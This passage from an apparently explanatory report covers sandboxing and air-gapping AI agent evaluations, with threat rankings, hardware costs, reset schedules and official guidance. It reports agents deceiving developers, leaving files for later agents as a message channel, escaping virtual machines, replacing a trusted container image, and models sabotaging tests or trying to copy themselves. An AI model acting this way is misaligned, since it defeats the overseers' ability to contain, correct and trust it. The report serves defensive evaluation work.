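| 2. People | Agents in AISI's tests tried to deceive real developers | Someone who reads its output and can act on it | Few, trained readers; fixed formats; two people to approve any physical action | Staff time |
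| 3. Leftovers on disk | Agents at OpenAI and AISI reused earlier agents' files | Storage that outlasts the run | Rollback or a full overwrite after each run | Seconds to minutes per run |
| 4. Escape from a virtual machine | OpenAI's red-team agents escaped from hardened ones | A flaw in the hypervisor or its settings | One physical machine per agent, reimaged between runs | More machines, longer resets |
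| 5. Altered reference media | An agent at OpenAI replaced a trusted container image | Write access to the place where the image is stored | A write-once disc or write blocker, with the digest kept elsewhere | Low |
| 6. Management and start-up firmware | Five known implants by human attackers | Administrator rights on the physical machine and weak protection | A write-protected chip, no management controller, and a check from outside | Low to set up; staff time for each check |
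| 7. Drive and accelerator firmware | Spies altered drive firmware | Administrator rights and detailed knowledge of the device | A tool host without drives or accelerators | Low for a tool host; very high for a model server |
| 8. Physical covert channels | Laboratory experiments only | A receiver within range | No phones, microphones or speakers; some distance between machines | Low, unless the evaluator wants a shielded room |

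People rank second among the threats because an air gap doesn't remove them. On an isolated machine with a few well-trained readers, this threat might drop to fourth or fifth.

Leftovers from earlier runs are a more realistic threat than escapes from virtual machines because an agent can leave a file for its successor without defeating any protection. An escape requires a security flaw, but agents have many chances to find one over a series of runs. If each run had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs would be about 63%.

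Altered reference media would rank last if the evaluator kept the image on a disc in a read-only drive, but an evaluator can't simply put all firmware out of reach. Firmware threats rank sixth and seventh mainly for lack of evidence, so a single well-documented case involving an AI agent would move them up.

### Equipment and accelerators

Tool hosts are cheap. If a simple computer costs $1,000, and the write blocker, chip programmer and switched power outlets for all ten hosts cost $2,000 in total, ten isolated tool hosts cost about $12,000. These prices, like those in the next two paragraphs, are assumptions meant only to show the scale.

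Putting the model server inside the air gap costs far more. A terabyte of weights needs at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which means two servers with eight accelerators each. At $30,000 per accelerator, the 16 accelerators would cost $480,000. Anthropic's weights are larger than that, and three terabytes would need 40 accelerators in five servers, for $1.2 million. Newer accelerators have more memory, so an evaluator would need fewer but pay more for each.

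Twelve runs of Zero Energy come to about $2,000 in model usage at the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra. An outside tester who uses the developer's servers pays for a few days of computing, but one who builds an isolated model server has to buy machines that may sit idle between tests. The developer already owns suitable machines, so it makes more sense to run the isolated test on its premises.

Outside testers are in a poor position to demand an air gap with the model's weights inside it, which would require much more cooperation than companies now usually give. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers often share a single connection to the model, with limits on how much they can use it. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that companies give this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

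### Staff and delay

Isolation takes people away from other work. After its July incident, AISI assigned several teams to security, with help from the NCSC, and resumed most of its evaluations only around 1 October, nine weeks after detecting the problem. AISI described this as the first phase of the work. OpenAI also lost time when it paused some training in August, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

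These delays are a good argument for spending money on isolation in advance, but a weak one for more thorough resets, which would have made little difference to either incident.

Delay is harder to accept before a model's release. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on the 17th. At the median run time, twelve consecutive runs would have taken almost eight days, so AISI must have run several at once. An evaluator with so little time can't add a week of resets at the end, but can prepare more machines beforehand.

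Tests are also becoming more expensive. A customer asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder cyber test in which models exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. This kind of test has an extra need for strong isolation, because an agent that leaked a flaw would put everyone at risk and make the flaw useless for the next test.

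### What a test loses without the internet

One AI company told EquiStamp that its model could find new flaws by searching the open internet. That would be cheaper than buying them, but it would expose real systems to an agent during a hacking test, much as in AISI's July incident.

Zero Energy shows that a cyber test can work without internet access. AISI kept access off throughout, and the test still distinguished the two Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol. The models built or repaired tools when they needed them. An evaluator can also copy a fixed set of tools and documents into the closed network before the run, since human attackers would bring their own.

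Some abilities, such as deceiving a stranger over several days, depend on live sites and people. In the supply-chain tests, AISI studied this kind of behaviour with Petri, a program in which another language model writes the responses of every computer and person in the scenario. The agent's actions are only simulated, so there is no tool host to isolate or reset. However, the simulation can contain mistakes. An agent that notices them may behave differently, and an attack that works against simulated software might fail against real software.

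The problem goes beyond the internet. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce classified networks, military systems or real crises, and argues that, after recent containment failures, they shouldn't try. It recommends that evaluators publish a test's limits along with its score. For an air-gapped test, this means listing which tools the agent had and what it could not reach.

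### A worked example: 1,000 runs

Suppose an evaluator does 1,000 runs and resets the machine after each one. The reset times below are assumptions, but a ten-minute reimage is plausible for a small drive, and Bolted prepared a checked server in less than four minutes.

| Reset after every run | Assumed time | Total on one machine | Elapsed time with ten machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back a virtual machine | 1 second | 17 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
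| Reimage the physical machine | 10 minutes | 7 days | 17 hours |
| Reimage it and rewrite its firmware | 45 minutes | 31 days | 3 days |

Resets add proportionally less time when runs are longer. If each run takes five minutes, 1,000 runs take three and a half days on one machine, and a ten-minute reimage for each run triples that. If each run takes 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the same reimages add about 1%, and even the 45-minute reset adds only 5%. Thorough resets are therefore practical in long agent tests, where an agent also has the most time to cause trouble.

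Spare machines can prevent resets from delaying the evaluation. To keep ten agents constantly working on one-hour runs, an evaluator needs 12 machines if a reset takes ten minutes and 18 if it takes 45. At the assumed price of $1,000 each, the eight spare machines needed for 45-minute resets cost $8,000.

Extra machines don't save labour, however. If rewriting the firmware takes 15 minutes of a technician's time, 1,000 rewrites take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. The technician may also damage a chip or put it back wrongly. The labour and the risk of damage are the main reasons not to rewrite firmware after every run.

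A mixed schedule takes much less time. The evaluator could roll back a virtual machine after most runs, reimage the physical machine after every tenth run, and rewrite the firmware after every hundredth. Over 1,000 runs on one machine, the 900 rollbacks, 90 reimages and ten firmware rewrites take about 23 hours in total. The technician's share falls to two and a half hours.

The schedule also gives a weaker guarantee, because an agent that escaped its virtual machine could affect up to nine later runs, and one that altered the firmware could affect up to 99. If the evaluator compares the firmware with the reference copy before each rewrite, they can at least tell which hundred scores are suspect when it has changed. A network like Zero Energy suits this approach because it simulates many computers at once. Thirty physical machines would need thirty resets after each run, while thirty virtual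 machines on one isolated server need only one reimage.

### What official guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. It covers tests in which agents can run code or use tools, login details or networks, as well as tests with a model's safeguards reduced or switched off. Its main readers are the senior staff who authorise such tests. It has four key actions:

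- Work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.
- Give the agent few permissions, and login details that expire soon and that staff can quickly cancel.
- Rehearse the emergency shutdown, and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test.
- Fix flaws, and use what each incident and evaluation teaches to improve later tests.

The guide also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The 2026 incidents support all this advice. Short-lived login details, for example, would have made it harder for agents at OpenAI to use the package service as a shared message board. But none of the guide's four key actions calls for an air gap or a reset between runs, so an evaluator who followed only these could still let one agent leave files for the next.

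AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) is mainly for companies that develop frontier models. It argues that risks now appear earlier, during development, and that several of the practices meant to manage them haven't kept up with progress in AI. The British prime minister had committed in September to work towards principles and standards for secure development. Rather than impose requirements, AISI wants to work with the companies to develop best practice that could later become the basis for formal technical standards. The Australian guide is therefore more useful to someone who has to run a test next week, while AISI's proposals may have more influence on how developers build their research networks.

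RAND, an American research organisation, approached the problem from the attacker's side. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that each should withstand:

| Level | Attackers | Scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
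| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-level organisations in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable of them, in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels concern the theft of weights, so they apply more to the model server than to the tool host. They also help an evaluator specify how much protection a test needs. But money has become a poor measure of an attacker's skill. A median solve of Zero Energy cost $168 and took less than a day, within the level 1 budget, though few amateurs could break into a hardened company network. The public can't use GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, but the evaluator's own agent may be able to break into such a network. An evaluator should therefore choose a level by what the agent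 can do, whatever its computing costs.

Level 5, the strongest protection, may reduce a developer's flexibility, among other drawbacks, because the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues might rule out training one model across several sites. Isolation is much easier for an evaluator with one model server and a few tool hosts, because the evaluator doesn't have to train a model or serve customers from inside the air gap.

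### Matching the measures to the test

A routine test might give a released model 1,000 coding problems with its safeguards on. The safeguards reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. *Path to Astra* reports that in OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

For a test like this, it is enough to give each run a new virtual machine with no internet access and a read-only copy of the packages the tasks need. Rolling back all the runs takes 17 minutes. The evaluator can reimage the physical machine weekly, or immediately if anything looks wrong. An air gap would add little, since the harness has to reach the developer's model over the internet. It is more important to keep passwords and other people's work off the tool host.

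A cyber test with the safeguards off needs physical isolation, because the evaluator is asking a capable model to attack things. All the machines that the agent can reach, including package stores and log servers, should be on a closed network with nothing else on it. If the model server has to stay outside, the only link should run through the harness and carry text of limited length. A person or a monitoring system should watch the runs live and be able to cut the power. The evaluator should reimage the physical machines between runs where time allows, and always before testing a different model, so that no model can benefit from what another left behind. Reading the firmware chips before the first run and after the last is also worthwhile, and takes a few hours of staff time for ten machines.

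If a model is suspected of hostile aims, for example because it has already sabotaged a test or tried to copy itself, its weights should also be kept inside the air gap, on a model server that does nothing else. The tool host should have no drive, add-in cards or management controller, and should keep its firmware in a write-protected chip. Its only link should be a serial line to the harness. Only scores in a fixed format should routinely leave the air gap, and two people should approve anything else that leaves.

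The evaluator will probably want fewer runs of such a model and more time to study each one. For fifty runs, fully resetting the machine and its firmware takes about 38 hours and requires about 13 hours of a technician's time. When the test is over, scrapping a few $1,000 computers costs less than working out whether they are clean. The model server is too expensive to scrap, so it should stay inside the air gap and be used to test other suspect models.
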